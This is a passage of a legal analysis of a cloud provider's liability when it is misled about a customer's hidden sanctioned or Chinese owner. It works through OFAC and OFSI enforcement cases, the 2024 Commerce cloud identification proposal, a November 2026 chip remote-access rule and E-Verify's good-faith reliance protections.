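For a single payment, a provider that persuades OFAC that it relied sensibly on the verifier, and so keeps its case out of the egregious class, faces a base penalty of about one twenty-first of the maximum. Reporting itself as well halves that base penalty. OFAC generally takes up to 25 percent off for a first violation, and the full reduction would bring the $188,850 down to about $142,000. It may also decide not to fine the provider at all.

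Good faith helps a provider much less when payments are monthly, because the cap applies to each payment separately. An honest provider that did not report itself would face a starting penalty of $4.5 million, which is more than the highest starting penalty in an egregious case that the provider had reported. OFAC can correct for this when it weighs the general factors, but the provider would then depend on OFAC's discretion rather than on a rule.

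### Failures by a vendor, a program and resellers

MidFirst Bank in Oklahoma City used a vendor that screened new customers, and existing customers whose details had changed, against the SDN List every day. The vendor screened the rest only once a month, but MidFirst thought the daily screening covered everyone. On September 21, 2020, at 12:36 p.m., OFAC added two of the bank's customers to the list. Between 2:00 and 5:48 that afternoon, MidFirst processed five payments for them, worth $604,000. Over the next two weeks it processed another 29, worth $9,879.02, until the vendor's monthly report flagged the two customers and the bank froze their accounts.

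MidFirst had reason to know that the vendor rescreened existing accounts only monthly, but OFAC issued a finding of violation without a fine (OFAC, 2022). It gave the bank credit for cooperating and for a clean record over the previous five years. It also took into account that 98 percent of the money, or $604,000, had moved within hours of the listing. Of that, $400,000 had only moved between one customer's own accounts at the bank. Even if the vendor had screened everyone overnight, it would have been too late to stop these transfers. The bank's misunderstanding probably accounts for less than $10,000 of the forbidden payments, but OFAC still published the case.

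John Smith, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Pushes Continuous Monitoring Enforcement* (2022), thought OFAC wanted every bank and company to call its vendor and ask how often the vendor screened existing customers.

Apple had a contract with SIS, a Slovenian software company that sold apps through the App Store. In February 2015, OFAC put SIS and its majority owner on the SDN List as drug traffickers. Apple screened its app developers the same day, but its software failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. ("D.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd.") Apple also had the right address for SIS and the owner's full name, but it had recorded him only as an account administrator, and it did not screen administrators. Apple took more than two years to identify SIS, and even then it kept paying for some of the apps, which SIS had transferred to another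 company.

Apple's maximum penalty was $74,331,860, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019). Apple had reported itself and OFAC classed the case as non-egregious, so the base penalty was $576,434, half of what Apple had collected from customers who downloaded the apps. Apple settled for $466,912. OFAC concluded that Apple had shown reckless disregard for US sanctions, citing "multiple points of failure" over a long period, and did not accept that the software was to blame. A year earlier, OFAC had penalized Cobham Holdings, whose screening had also returned no match for a sanctioned buyer (Report on Supply Chain Compliance, 2020).

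Microsoft's case is the closest to cloud computing. In Russia the company sold software through resellers, who dealt with the final customers and billed them. Some resellers did not tell Microsoft who those customers were, and Microsoft did not find out another way. It still activated the customers' software and provided services from servers in the United States and Ireland. Between 2012 and 2019, Microsoft and two subsidiaries committed 1,339 apparent violations, worth about $12.1 million, and in doing so supplied more than 100 blocked companies and people.

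The resellers caused only part of the problem. According to OFAC (2023), Microsoft sometimes held a customer's name, address and tax number in separate databases and did not combine them. Microsoft's screening also missed names in Russian and Chinese script, as well as companies that were not listed themselves but were at least 50 percent owned by sanctioned firms. After the screening rejected a subsidiary of a sanctioned Russian construction firm, some Microsoft employees in Russia deceived the rest of the company by placing the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym.

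The maximum penalty was about $404.6 million. Microsoft had reported itself, and OFAC again decided that the case was not egregious, so the base penalty was about $5.96 million. Microsoft settled for half of that, $2,980,265.86. It had investigated thoroughly, with more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers, and had rebuilt its screening. It also paid the Bureau of Industry and Security for related export violations.

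Apple and Microsoft each paid less than 1 percent of the maximum penalty, although OFAC found reckless disregard in both cases. If a reckless company's case can be classed as non-egregious, a provider that relied carefully on a good verifier should be able to get the same classification. But both companies had reported their violations and cooperated, so their settlements are a poor guide to what an honest provider would pay if OFAC found the violation first.

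In the Microsoft case, OFAC advised companies to have "sufficient visibility" into end users with whom they have a continuing relationship. A cloud provider has such a relationship because it serves the customer for as long as the contract lasts, whereas a firm that ships boxed software may never deal with the buyer again. A cloud provider that sells through resellers would therefore find it hard to argue that only the reseller could have found out who was using the chips.

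### Britain since June 2022

Britain adopted strict liability for civil sanctions penalties in June 2022. Before then, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the British Treasury, could penalize a firm only if it knew or had reasonable cause to suspect that it was breaking sanctions. For breaches on or after June 15, 2022, liability no longer depends on what the firm knew or suspected, according to OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026). Criminal offenses still require proof of the firm's state of mind. British sanctions also reach further than the American 50 Percent Rule, because they cover companies that a sanctioned person controls as well as those he owns.

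One set of payments to Okko, a Russian video streaming company, came before the change and another came after it. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, owned Okko when Britain sanctioned the bank on April 6, 2022. On May 17 Sberbank sold Okko to a company called New Opportunities, which was not then under sanctions. On June 29 Britain sanctioned New Opportunities too. Apple's Irish subsidiary paid Okko its share of App Store revenue through a bank account in London. Two of these payments, together worth £635,618.75, reached Okko on June 30 and July 28.

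Apple's subsidiary had asked Russian developers to certify their own status and had bought ownership data from outside vendors, who missed the sale. OFSI accepted in its notice, *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), that the subsidiary had "neither intent, knowledge nor cause to actually suspect" that the payments would break sanctions. It still set a penalty of £600,000, which fell to £390,000 because the company had reported itself and settled. Two earlier payments, made in April 2022 and worth £1,160,278.39 together, had gone to Okko and another company that Sberbank had owned. Strict liability had not yet begun, so OFSI did not treat these as breaches, but it counted them against the company when it judged the later payments.

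OFSI fined Deutsche Bank's London branch £165,000 for processing the June and July payments. The bank's vendor had added New Opportunities to its screening list but had no data on who owned Okko. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) for the bank records that Russian company registers had withdrawn information in mid-2022, which made the vendor's job harder. The two fines total £555,000, or 87 percent of the money that reached Okko. Neither notice mentions a penalty for a vendor.

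OFSI counted reliance on vendors against Apple's subsidiary but treated it as neutral for the bank. This is probably because Okko was Apple's own customer, so Apple could have asked who owned it, while the bank had no relationship with Okko and no general duty to investigate its customer's customers. On this approach, reliance counts for least when a firm could have asked its own customer, as a cloud provider can.

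In February 2023, a British citizen under UK sanctions used a genuine British passport to open an account at Halifax, a Bank of Scotland brand. The passport had no middle name and spelled the person's name a few letters differently from the sanctions list, as is common when Russian names are converted into English, and the bank's screening found no match. A genuine passport helps a US bank under the identification rules, but it gave Bank of Scotland no defense to a breach of sanctions.

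A separate check for politically prominent customers did match the name, however, and on February 20 an employee discovered that the customer was under sanctions. The employee wrongly concluded that both Britain and the European Union had lifted them, when only the European Union had. Of the £76,000 that went into the account, £75,000 arrived between that day and February 24, when the bank froze the account. OFSI considered that the bank had reasonable cause to suspect a breach from February 20, so the bank would probably have been liable for most of the money under the old standard as well. OFSI set the penalty at £320,000 and halved it to £160,000 for prompt disclosure. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) for this case, published in January, dates the fine to November 10, 2025. In a later blog post, *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), OFSI warned firms that "automation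 is not a safety net".

British penalties can be large even when the payments are small, because the maximum is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. Bank of Scotland paid about twice the sum that had passed through the account. In January 2026 OFSI announced that it would double the maximum to £2 million or the full value, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Akin's *UK OFSI Updates Enforcement and Monetary Penalties Guidance*.

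Since February 2026, OFSI has sorted cases by how severe the breach was and how well the firm behaved. Careful research into a customer's owners counts in the firm's favor if the firm reached a reasonable conclusion in good faith, and the firm has to prove this. If the firm behaved well and the breach was of medium severity, OFSI will usually publish the case without a fine. OFSI still expects to fine a well-behaved firm for a highly severe breach, with a starting point of up to 75 percent of the maximum. For a £4 million payment, the starting point could be as much as £1.5 million.

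### The Singapore customer with a sanctioned parent

The result in the Singapore case would be very different from the result under the bank rules if the parent were on the SDN List. If the local owner secretly held the shares for the parent, the provider would have been in breach from the first day, even though neither it nor the verifier did anything wrong. The provider's good faith would affect only the penalty. OFAC would have strong reason to treat the case as non-egregious and might well issue only a cautionary letter.

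If the verifier had the agreement but nobody there read it, the provider is equally liable, and the penalty may be higher. MidFirst had reason to know how often its vendor screened because the frequency was in its own contract. The provider can reply that, unlike MidFirst, it never had the agreement. That reply would be weak under OFSI's approach, which treats the conduct of anyone doing a firm's delegated compliance work as the firm's own. Under British sanctions law, the verifier's carelessness would therefore count against the provider, even though the American bank rule can excuse it.

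If the owner sold the company to the parent six weeks after the check, the provider's earlier dealings were lawful and the breach began on the day of the sale. This resembles the sale of Okko, except that the parent was already on the list when it bought the company. The provider would have had to ask about ownership again to discover the change, because screening the customer's name every day would have found nothing when neither the name nor the list had changed. FinCEN's relief from repeated ownership checks would not protect a US bank in the same position.

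### Is strict liability fair to a firm that was deceived?

Supporters of strict liability can point to how quickly money moves. MidFirst's customers moved $604,000 within six hours of being added to the sanctions list. If firms were liable only for what they knew, a bank that learned of new listings once a month could lawfully process payments in the meantime, and using a slower vendor would improve its legal position.

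It is also hard to establish what a large company knew. Some of Microsoft's employees in Russia knew who the customer was and hid it from everyone else at the company. Under a knowledge standard, the government and Microsoft could argue for years about whether those employees' knowledge counted as Microsoft's. Under strict liability, they could quickly settle whether a breach had occurred and argue about the size of the penalty.

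Strict liability may also improve the sources on which other firms rely, because a firm that has to answer for its vendor's mistakes has a good reason to correct them. OFSI records that Apple's subsidiary commissioned a report that suggested New Opportunities might own Okko, and then told its vendors. Microsoft shared its investigators' findings with a company that sells screening lists, which helped that company's other subscribers. Neither case proves that the companies acted because of strict liability.

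The main objection is that people should not be punished if they had no fair chance to know they were breaking a rule. American courts recognize a version of this principle, called fair notice. In 2014 ExxonMobil signed agreements with Rosneft, a Russian oil company that OFAC had not blocked. Rosneft's chief executive, Igor Sechin, who was on the SDN List, signed for the company. OFAC fined ExxonMobil $2 million, but a federal court in Texas threw out the penalty in 2019 because OFAC had not made clear that its rules forbade a sanctioned executive's signature on behalf of a company that was not itself blocked.

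That decision would not help a provider whose customer had hidden its owner. ExxonMobil knew all the relevant facts and was uncertain about how OFAC would read the rule, whereas this provider understands the rule but does not know who owns its customer. OFAC can answer that it has published both the names of sanctioned parties and the 50 Percent Rule, and that anyone who chooses to do business with a company bears the risk of not knowing who owns it.

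This answer is convincing for names on the list. Anyone can download the SDN List, and Apple's software should have recognized "d.o.o.". It is less convincing for unlisted companies that sanctioned persons own, because the government publishes the rule but not the facts needed to follow it. OFSI noted that press articles in May 2022 had reported the sale of Sberbank's digital businesses, but two large companies and professional data vendors all missed them, so it seems a lot to expect a smaller firm to find them. OFSI thought Apple's subsidiary would have been more likely to discover the owner if it had asked Okko directly. That is reasonable for a company that has nothing to hide, but a customer that has used a nominee to conceal its owner will presumably lie if asked.

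Regulators can also reply that they use their discretion to spare the innocent. OFSI's treatment of the June 30 payment gives this limited support. Apple's subsidiary had ordered the payment on June 6, and Britain sanctioned New Opportunities on June 29, the day before the money went out. OFSI still counted the payment as a breach, although it treated the timing as a mitigating factor and wrote that it had included the payment only because another followed a month later. A firm cannot plan around such leniency, because it learns whether it will benefit only after the breach.

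None of these cases shows how a regulator would treat a provider that asked all the right questions and received a convincingly forged answer. MidFirst had the missing information in its contract, and Apple had SIS's address. Apple's subsidiary had not asked Okko who owned it. Apple and Microsoft settled with OFAC, and Apple's subsidiary and Deutsche Bank gave up their right to appeal, so no court tested the regulators' reasoning. A provider deceived by a hidden nominee could reasonably expect OFAC to treat it leniently, but no rule would require OFAC to do so.

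## How US cloud and chip rules treat a provider that was misled

Cloud providers have less legal guidance than banks and sanctions lawyers, who can draw on decades of rules and cases. An unfinished Commerce Department proposal would have made providers check who their customers are, and a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts whom they may supply with large amounts of computing power.

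### What the 2024 proposal would have required

The January 2024 proposal covered any US person that sells infrastructure as a service, including US companies that only resell another provider's. Commenters argued that covering foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the presidential order behind the proposal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security left those subsidiaries out. This matters in the Singapore case, where the provider is US-owned but the company that signs the contract may well be a Malaysian subsidiary. The proposal might still have reached that subsidiary as a foreign reseller if it resold capacity from an account with its US parent.

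The proposal would have required a covered provider to verify each foreign customer and each foreign beneficial owner before opening the account. It largely excluded customers whose beneficial owners were all Americans. A foreigner who passed as an American would therefore have escaped most of the checks, so the provider would have had to use "reasonable due diligence" to test a customer's claim to be American.

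The proposal was stricter about documents than the bank rule. A bank that accepts a passport does not have to check that a government validly issued it. The proposal would have required a cloud provider's written program to include a "method for ascertaining the documents are valid", though the clause does not specify a method that would work for a foreign passport or a share register.

Much of the rest of the proposal resembles the bank rule, including the "reasonable belief" standard, the choice between documents and other evidence, and the requirement to plan for failed verification. But it has no equivalent of the clause that lets a bank rely on another institution, and none of its operative sections would have let a provider treat a check by a bank, an accredited verifier or a registry as its own.

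The closest provision is a clause for companies that only resell US cloud services. A reseller could, by agreement with the original provider, "reference, use, or adopt" that provider's customer identification program. The Bureau added "rely on" in the preamble, but those words are not in the clause. Either way, the reseller would have borrowed only the written procedures and would still have had to apply them to its own customers.

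Providers could evidently have delegated verification to outside contractors, because the proposal would have required them to describe to Commerce the services and software they used for it. If a contractor skipped the checks, the provider would have failed to carry out its own program, which the proposal listed as a violation. If the contractor worked carefully but was fooled by a good forgery, the provider would have had a better defense, since its procedures only had to support a reasonable belief about the customer's identity.

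The Bureau may not have deliberately rejected a reliance clause. The bank regulators' 2002 draft had none either, and the regulators added one after banks asked. The Bureau invited comments on several ideas that could have led to one: accepting digital identification, requiring outside audits, having Commerce approve every provider's program, and basing exemptions on "safe harbor activities". Commerce's approval would at least have let a provider show that the government had seen and accepted its procedures.

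### Answering for a foreign reseller

If a German company bought capacity from a US provider and resold it, the proposal would have required the US provider to make sure that the German company had a written identification program and followed it. The US provider would also have had to give Commerce a copy of the program within ten days of a request and file a certification about it every year. It would not have had to identify the German company's customers itself.

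If the provider received evidence that the program was a sham, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have had 30 days to end the relationship if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problems, or if continuing otherwise increased the risk of malicious use. Willfully avoiding the facts could have counted as knowledge here too, so a provider could not have gained time by not reading complaints about a reseller.

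The proposal is inconsistent about how much blame an innocent provider could bear. The preamble describes a duty to terminate the reseller relationship within 30 days of evidence that the reseller has failed to comply, but doesn't mention the reseller's chance to fix the problem. The list of violations includes "continuing to transact" with a reseller that has no working program, but doesn't mention what the provider knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected unintentional violations to lead mostly to civil penalties, so it evidently thought a provider could break the rule without meaning to. The maximum civil penalty would have been the IEEPA maximum that applies in sanctions cases.

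A provider could answer that the list of violations refers back to the clause with the 30-day procedure, and so includes that clause's conditions. This argument would have been easier to make if the Bureau had used the wording of a separate clause on reporting foreign customers who train large AI models. That clause only required a provider to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its resellers complied.

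The yearly certifications carried a further risk, because a false or misleading statement to Commerce would have been a violation even if the provider made it through somebody else. The statement would also have counted as continuing until the provider corrected it. If the US provider passed on the German reseller's description of checks that the reseller never did, the provider might have been liable. A description that was accurate in March could also have become false by June if the reseller had stopped checking.

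### An exemption for providers that fight abuse

A provider could have avoided the identification requirements by setting up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" and asking the Secretary of Commerce to approve it. The provider would have watched for red flags, responded to them, and kept its list of them up to date. The Secretary would have considered how well the provider supervised its resellers, whether it helped law enforcement, and whether it had joined an industry group that shared data on abuse.

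The identification rule would not have applied to an exempt provider, so the provider could not have broken it by misidentifying a customer. This exemption was the closest thing in the proposal to a safe harbor. But the Secretary could have revoked it at any time, and an exempt provider would still have had to report large AI training runs and comply with sanctions and export controls.

The exemption also does little to expose hidden owners, because the proposal defined a red flag as a sign of possible malicious cyber activity. A Chinese company that rents chips through a Singapore subsidiary to train an ordinary language model may show no such sign, so a provider could run an excellent abuse program and never have a reason to ask who owned the customer.

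Commerce appears neither to have finalized the proposal nor to have formally withdrawn it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The proposal lost part of its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order behind the duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training. The identity checks came from an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021. The proposal binds nobody for now, but it is the fullest account of what Commerce thought a cloud provider should check.

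### What the November 2026 rule restricts

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for artificial intelligence.) The Treasury's own sanctions impose strict liability, but this rule has a knowledge standard.

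The rule, at 15 CFR 744.24, applies to anyone who exports advanced chips, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a country. They need a license if they have knowledge that a data center will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule does not ban cloud rentals as such. The Bureau will decide license applications case by case.

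A chip seller can need a license to ship to a data center, and the data center can need one later if it changes how it uses the chips. For example, a provider in Malaysia might buy 1,000 chips to serve a local bank and rent them to a Chinese company two years later. The rule treats the new use as a transfer, even though the chips never leave the rack. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even if the company that now holds the chips had no part in the original purchase.

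The threshold of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. The count covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one. The table shows how this would work for customers with a Chinese parent company.

| Rental to customers with a Chinese parent | Total processing performance | Above the threshold? |
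|---|---|---|
| One customer, 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| One customer, 1,000 H100s at one site | 15.8 million | Yes |
| One customer, 500 H100s at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million | Yes |
| One customer, 500 H100s at each of two unlinked sites | 7.9 million per site | No |
| Two unrelated customers, 400 H100s each at one site | 12.6 million | Probably |

The last row is uncertain because it depends on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all such customers together. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve these customers from the rest, which suggests the firm expects the Bureau to add the customers together. If the Bureau does, one misidentified customer could push a provider over the threshold even if that customer's own rental is small. For example, a provider that knowingly rents 600 H100s to one Chinese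 company, and stays below the threshold, could exceed it by renting another 200 to a Singapore company whose Chinese parent it did not identify.

The rule also covers indirect access. A genuine Singapore company with Singapore owners might rent the chips and then sell the computing time to a company in Shanghai. The provider could identify its own customer correctly and still supply the Shanghai company. As with Microsoft's resellers in Russia, the provider would need to find out who the final user was.

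The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users. To use this exemption, a provider has to know what the customer runs on the chips as well as who the customer is. Company registers don't record what a customer runs on chips, and the provider may have little evidence beyond the customer's word.

### Whether a clean certificate disproves knowledge

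Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is very probably true or will very probably happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning others. The Bureau of Industry and Security used a similar definition in the 2024 proposal.

Ordinary carelessness seems to fall outside this definition. But the definition treats "reason to know" as another way of saying "knowledge", so the government could argue that a provider should have worked out the truth. The provider could reply that the definition still requires awareness, and that it did not deliberately avoid a question it never thought of.

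A clean registry entry or certificate is evidence of what the provider believed, but it does not by itself disprove knowledge, because other evidence can outweigh it. Suppose a verifier names a Singaporean as the customer's only owner, but the customer's engineers all log in from Shanghai and a Chinese company pays the bills. A provider that sees all this can hardly claim that the certificate removed its suspicions.

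The certificate may also not show where the customer has its headquarters. The November rule applies if the headquarters are in China, whoever owns the company. A company register lists a registered address, which may be an accountant's office, and an ownership report lists shareholders. Neither would show that the managers of a Singapore-registered, Singaporean-owned company all work in Shenzhen.

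The rules are less clear about how far a provider has to look beyond the certificate. Under the Bureau's long-standing "Know Your Customer" guidance, exporters need not look behind a customer's statements unless they see red flags or a rule expressly requires them to. The government has been adding to these red flags, and a chip rule from December 2024 included eight new ones, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A provider will find it hard to argue that it saw nothing suspicious if its customer matched a published red flag.

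The November rule probably counts as an express requirement to look further. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China or the other restricted countries. The search is wider than the license requirement. If an investor in Beijing owns 10 percent of a Singapore customer, the provider should apparently find out, even though a 10 percent shareholder would not normally be the customer's ultimate parent.

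The summary does not define "robust" or mention relying on someone else's research. It describes the research as "part of complying with this new control", which can be read two ways. The research could be a separate duty, so a provider that did none would be in breach even if all its customers were acceptable. Or it could matter only when a customer turns out to have a Chinese parent and the government has to show what the provider knew. The second reading fits the wording better. Even under that reading, the government would have a good argument that a provider that did almost no research had willfully avoided the facts.

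### The misled provider under the knowledge standard

In the Singapore case, the provider probably did not need a license if the local owner held the shares under an agreement that the customer hid from everyone, because the provider did not know that the customer's parent was in China. It had consulted two sources, and neither showed a link to China. Under sanctions law, the provider would have been in breach from the first day.

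The government's best reply would be that two documents were not robust research for a rental of this size. The Bureau put Singapore and Malaysia on a short list of countries with a high risk of diversion, and a small local company that suddenly wants a thousand chips should be able to explain who is paying for them. This argument would be much stronger if the provider had noticed the mismatch and not asked about it.

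If the verifier had the agreement in its file but nobody there read it, the provider would probably still escape liability. Even if the verifier was the provider's agent, there would be no knowledge of the agreement's contents to attribute to the provider. But if one of the verifier's analysts had read the agreement and left it out of the report, the government could argue that a company knows what its agent learns while working for it.

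This leaves a gap that the US bank rule tries to avoid by requiring the relied-on firm to have its own legal duty. A firm that verifies a provider's cloud customers does not export or transfer any chips by doing so, so the license requirement would not normally apply to it. If it carelessly overlooks the agreement, it may owe the provider compensation under their contract, but quite possibly nobody has broken the export rule.

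If the owner sold the company to the Chinese parent six weeks after the check, the provider's liability depends on when it learned of the sale. In the part of the preamble on later changes of use, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that an operator must get a license if its data center "starts providing" the computing power. This is slightly worrying for providers because the Bureau did not repeat there that the operator must know whom it is serving. Morrison Foerster, however, describes knowledge as a condition for transfers within a country as well as for exports. On that reading, the provider is safe until it learns of the sale or becomes aware that one has very probably happened. It then has to stop the service or get a license.

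Each company in the supply chain is normally judged on its own knowledge. If a server maker sells chips to a data center whose manager lies about the intended customers, the data center needs a license and the server maker probably does not. There may be an exception for foreign-made equipment with only a small amount of US content, which can normally qualify for an exemption from US export rules. Morrison Foerster warns that companies cannot use that exemption when there is knowledge of a prohibited use "at any point in the supply chain". Read literally, this means that an innocent company could lose the exemption because another company knew of a prohibited use.

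### Customers who signed before the rule

Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese parents when the rule took effect need a license to continue. They must obtain it within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips could hurt a cloud provider more than a fine.

A misled provider will not apply for a license for a customer it believes to be Singaporean. But the deadline gives it a reason to recheck its large existing customers, particularly those it signed up when the location of a customer's ultimate parent did not affect whether the rental was legal. A certificate from 2025 may have been adequate for its purpose without mentioning the parent.

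Providers that knew they had Chinese customers could for years point to the Bureau's published position that supplying computing power remotely was not subject to the export regulations. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's statements about the legal status of those earlier rentals "significant but contestable". If the government tried to punish a provider for rentals that ended before November 2026, the provider could argue, much as ExxonMobil did, that it had not had fair notice. That argument depends on the government's own statements about the law, so it would not help a provider that relied on what a verifier said about a customer.

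### How chip factories rely on approved firms

The export rules already contain a detailed scheme for relying on other firms, but it is for chip factories. A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and a packaging company may then assemble and test them. Neither necessarily knows what the designer will do with the finished product. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it was responding to public requests for more due diligence procedures and wanted to help foundries and packaging companies comply.

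A foundry must presume that certain advanced logic chips are powerful enough for export controls to apply and that the designer intends them for data centers. Unless the foundry can overcome this presumption, it must treat such a chip as a controlled AI chip, even if the designer says it is for a phone.

The foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is "approved", meaning it is on a government list, or "authorized", meaning it meets conditions in the rule. For other designers, the 2025 rule offered further routes, such as having an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100, a leading AI chip, has 80 billion.

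In this last route, the foundry relies on another firm for a fact that it may be unable to check once the chip has left its factory. The government has chosen which firms may supply that fact, and an engineer can establish it by examining the product. A cloud customer's ownership is much harder to establish, because the decisive evidence may be a private agreement.

The November 2026 rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption for some designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Morrison Foerster explains that this depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change affects designers in places that need a license to receive advanced AI chips. The same rule added Singapore and Malaysia to those places, so a Singapore designer would presumably have fewer options than before. A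 foundry must now get the designer's location and parent right before it can know which assurances it may use, so a hidden Chinese parent could defeat this scheme too.

The scheme has a clear advantage for a foundry over a general instruction to be robust, because the foundry knows in advance which firms' statements count. A cloud provider can choose any verifier, but it can't tell from the November rule's summary whether the government will consider that choice good enough. Providers can ask for a clearer standard in their comments on the rule, which are due by January 19, 2027.

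### Listed owners and a bill in Congress

The Bureau's Affiliates Rule, which is on hold until January 10, 2027, could also make a misled provider's position worse. It would extend the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, much as OFAC's 50 Percent Rule does for sanctions.

If the Affiliates Rule returns and the hidden Chinese parent is on the Entity List, its Singapore subsidiary will count as listed too. A company that ships chips to the subsidiary without a license could be liable even if it did not know who owned the subsidiary. The knowledge standard in the November rule would not protect the company, because the Entity List restrictions apply separately.

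The outcome is less clear for a provider that rents the subsidiary only a small number of chips and keeps them in its own building. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley Rein's analysis, describes the November rule as narrowing, but not entirely reversing, the Bureau's old position on remote computing. A rental below the threshold might therefore still fall outside the export rules, even if the customer counts as listed. Depending on this would be a considerable risk, because the provider could also face strict liability under OFAC's rules if the parent is under financial sanctions.

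Congress could remove some of this uncertainty. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even with the new power, Commerce would have to decide whether a provider should be liable for a customer it had honestly misidentified.

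## Who answers when a government registry or database is wrong

When a provider looks a customer up in a government record, the government sometimes takes responsibility for the answer. Depending on the record, a firm that relied on a wrong answer may escape liability altogether, may be able to use its search as evidence that it took care, or may be no better off than if it had never looked. For example, a genuine British passport did not give Bank of Scotland a defense.

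### A database that protects its users

US employers who use E-Verify get full protection, at least on paper. E-Verify is an online Department of Homeland Security (DHS) service that compares details from a new employee's documents with DHS and Social Security records. Employers have had to inspect such documents since 1986 but found it hard to tell whether they were valid, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Employers have used E-Verify for years* (2025). Congress authorized the service in 1996 to help them. It is optional for many employers, and about a fifth of US employers use it.

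The employer enters the worker's name, date of birth and identification numbers, and the system usually confirms at once that the person may work. If the details don't match, it issues a "tentative nonconfirmation", which the worker can contest. The employer must not dismiss the worker over the mismatch unless the nonconfirmation becomes final.

The 1996 act, whose text is in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324a*, protects employers in two ways. Under section 402, an employer that follows the program's rules and obtains a confirmation is presumed not to have knowingly hired an unauthorized worker, though the government can rebut this presumption with evidence. Section 403 frees participating employers from civil and criminal liability "under any law" for anything they do in "good faith reliance on information provided through the confirmation system".

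The two clauses overlap, because an employer with complete immunity has little use for a presumption, but they probably matter in different disputes. If the government doubts that an employer acted honestly, it must produce evidence to overcome the presumption. The immunity also covers claims by other people, so a worker who loses her job because of a mistaken final nonconfirmation would have trouble suing the employer that acted on it.

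E-Verify's immunity adds less than it seems to for an employer accused of hiring somebody without the right to work. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Shen (2026) points out in *Request for ICE to Reconsider March 2026 Form I-9 Enforcement Policy Changes* that the offense already requires knowledge. An honest employer who accepted a good forgery would therefore have a defense even without E-Verify. The same immunity would protect a cloud provider much more under sanctions law, where acting honestly is not a defense.

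Employers remain responsible for their own mistakes and dishonesty. *E-Verify flaws exposed in ICE raid at Phoenix sports grill* (Gonzalez and Ruelas, 2026) reports that a kitchen manager at the Zipps Sports Grill chain in Phoenix admitted overseeing the hiring of mostly undocumented workers with fraudulent documents. An employer who knows the documents are false cannot claim to have relied on E-Verify in good faith.

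An employer could also be fined for clerical errors on Form I-9, even if E-Verify correctly confirmed the worker. Employers use the form to record their inspection of a worker's documents, and E-Verify works from it. Since 1996 the law has given employers ten days to correct technical mistakes on the form, but the Chamber of Commerce complains that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that enforces these rules, effectively took this chance away from good-faith employers in March 2026.

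### How often E-Verify clears the wrong person

The research company Westat evaluated E-Verify for DHS. Its *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009) estimates that the system wrongly cleared about 54 percent of the unauthorized workers whom employers checked between April and June 2008, but was correct in about 96 percent of all cases.

Both figures can be true because most new hires were authorized. Out of every 1,000 workers, about 938 were authorized and 62 were not. E-Verify initially cleared 931 of the authorized workers and 33 of the unauthorized ones. An employer could therefore be almost 97 percent sure that a cleared worker was authorized, but could already have been 94 percent sure before any check. If only a few cloud customers have a hidden Chinese parent, a registry could likewise be right about nearly every customer and still miss most of those few.

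The 54 percent figure is uncertain. Westat had records of all 1.7 million checks from those three months, but it could not directly observe which workers were really authorized. It therefore used a model with assumptions drawn from government statistics and immigration experts. Under other plausible assumptions, the share of unauthorized workers whom the system cleared ranged from 37 to 64 percent.

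Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012) focuses on errors affecting people who were allowed to work. It estimates that these people received 6 percent of final nonconfirmations in fiscal year 2009. In December 2025, testimony to the House Education and Workforce Committee still cited the 2012 evaluation for E-Verify's error rates.

Employers were using E-Verify far more by the first half of fiscal year 2025, when they checked 21.3 million new hires and the system confirmed 97.8 percent of them almost instantly, according to Jenks's testimony to Congress. This rate does not measure accuracy, because it counts wrongly cleared workers as confirmed. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general made ten recommendations for improving the system, including its identity checks (DHS OIG, 2021).

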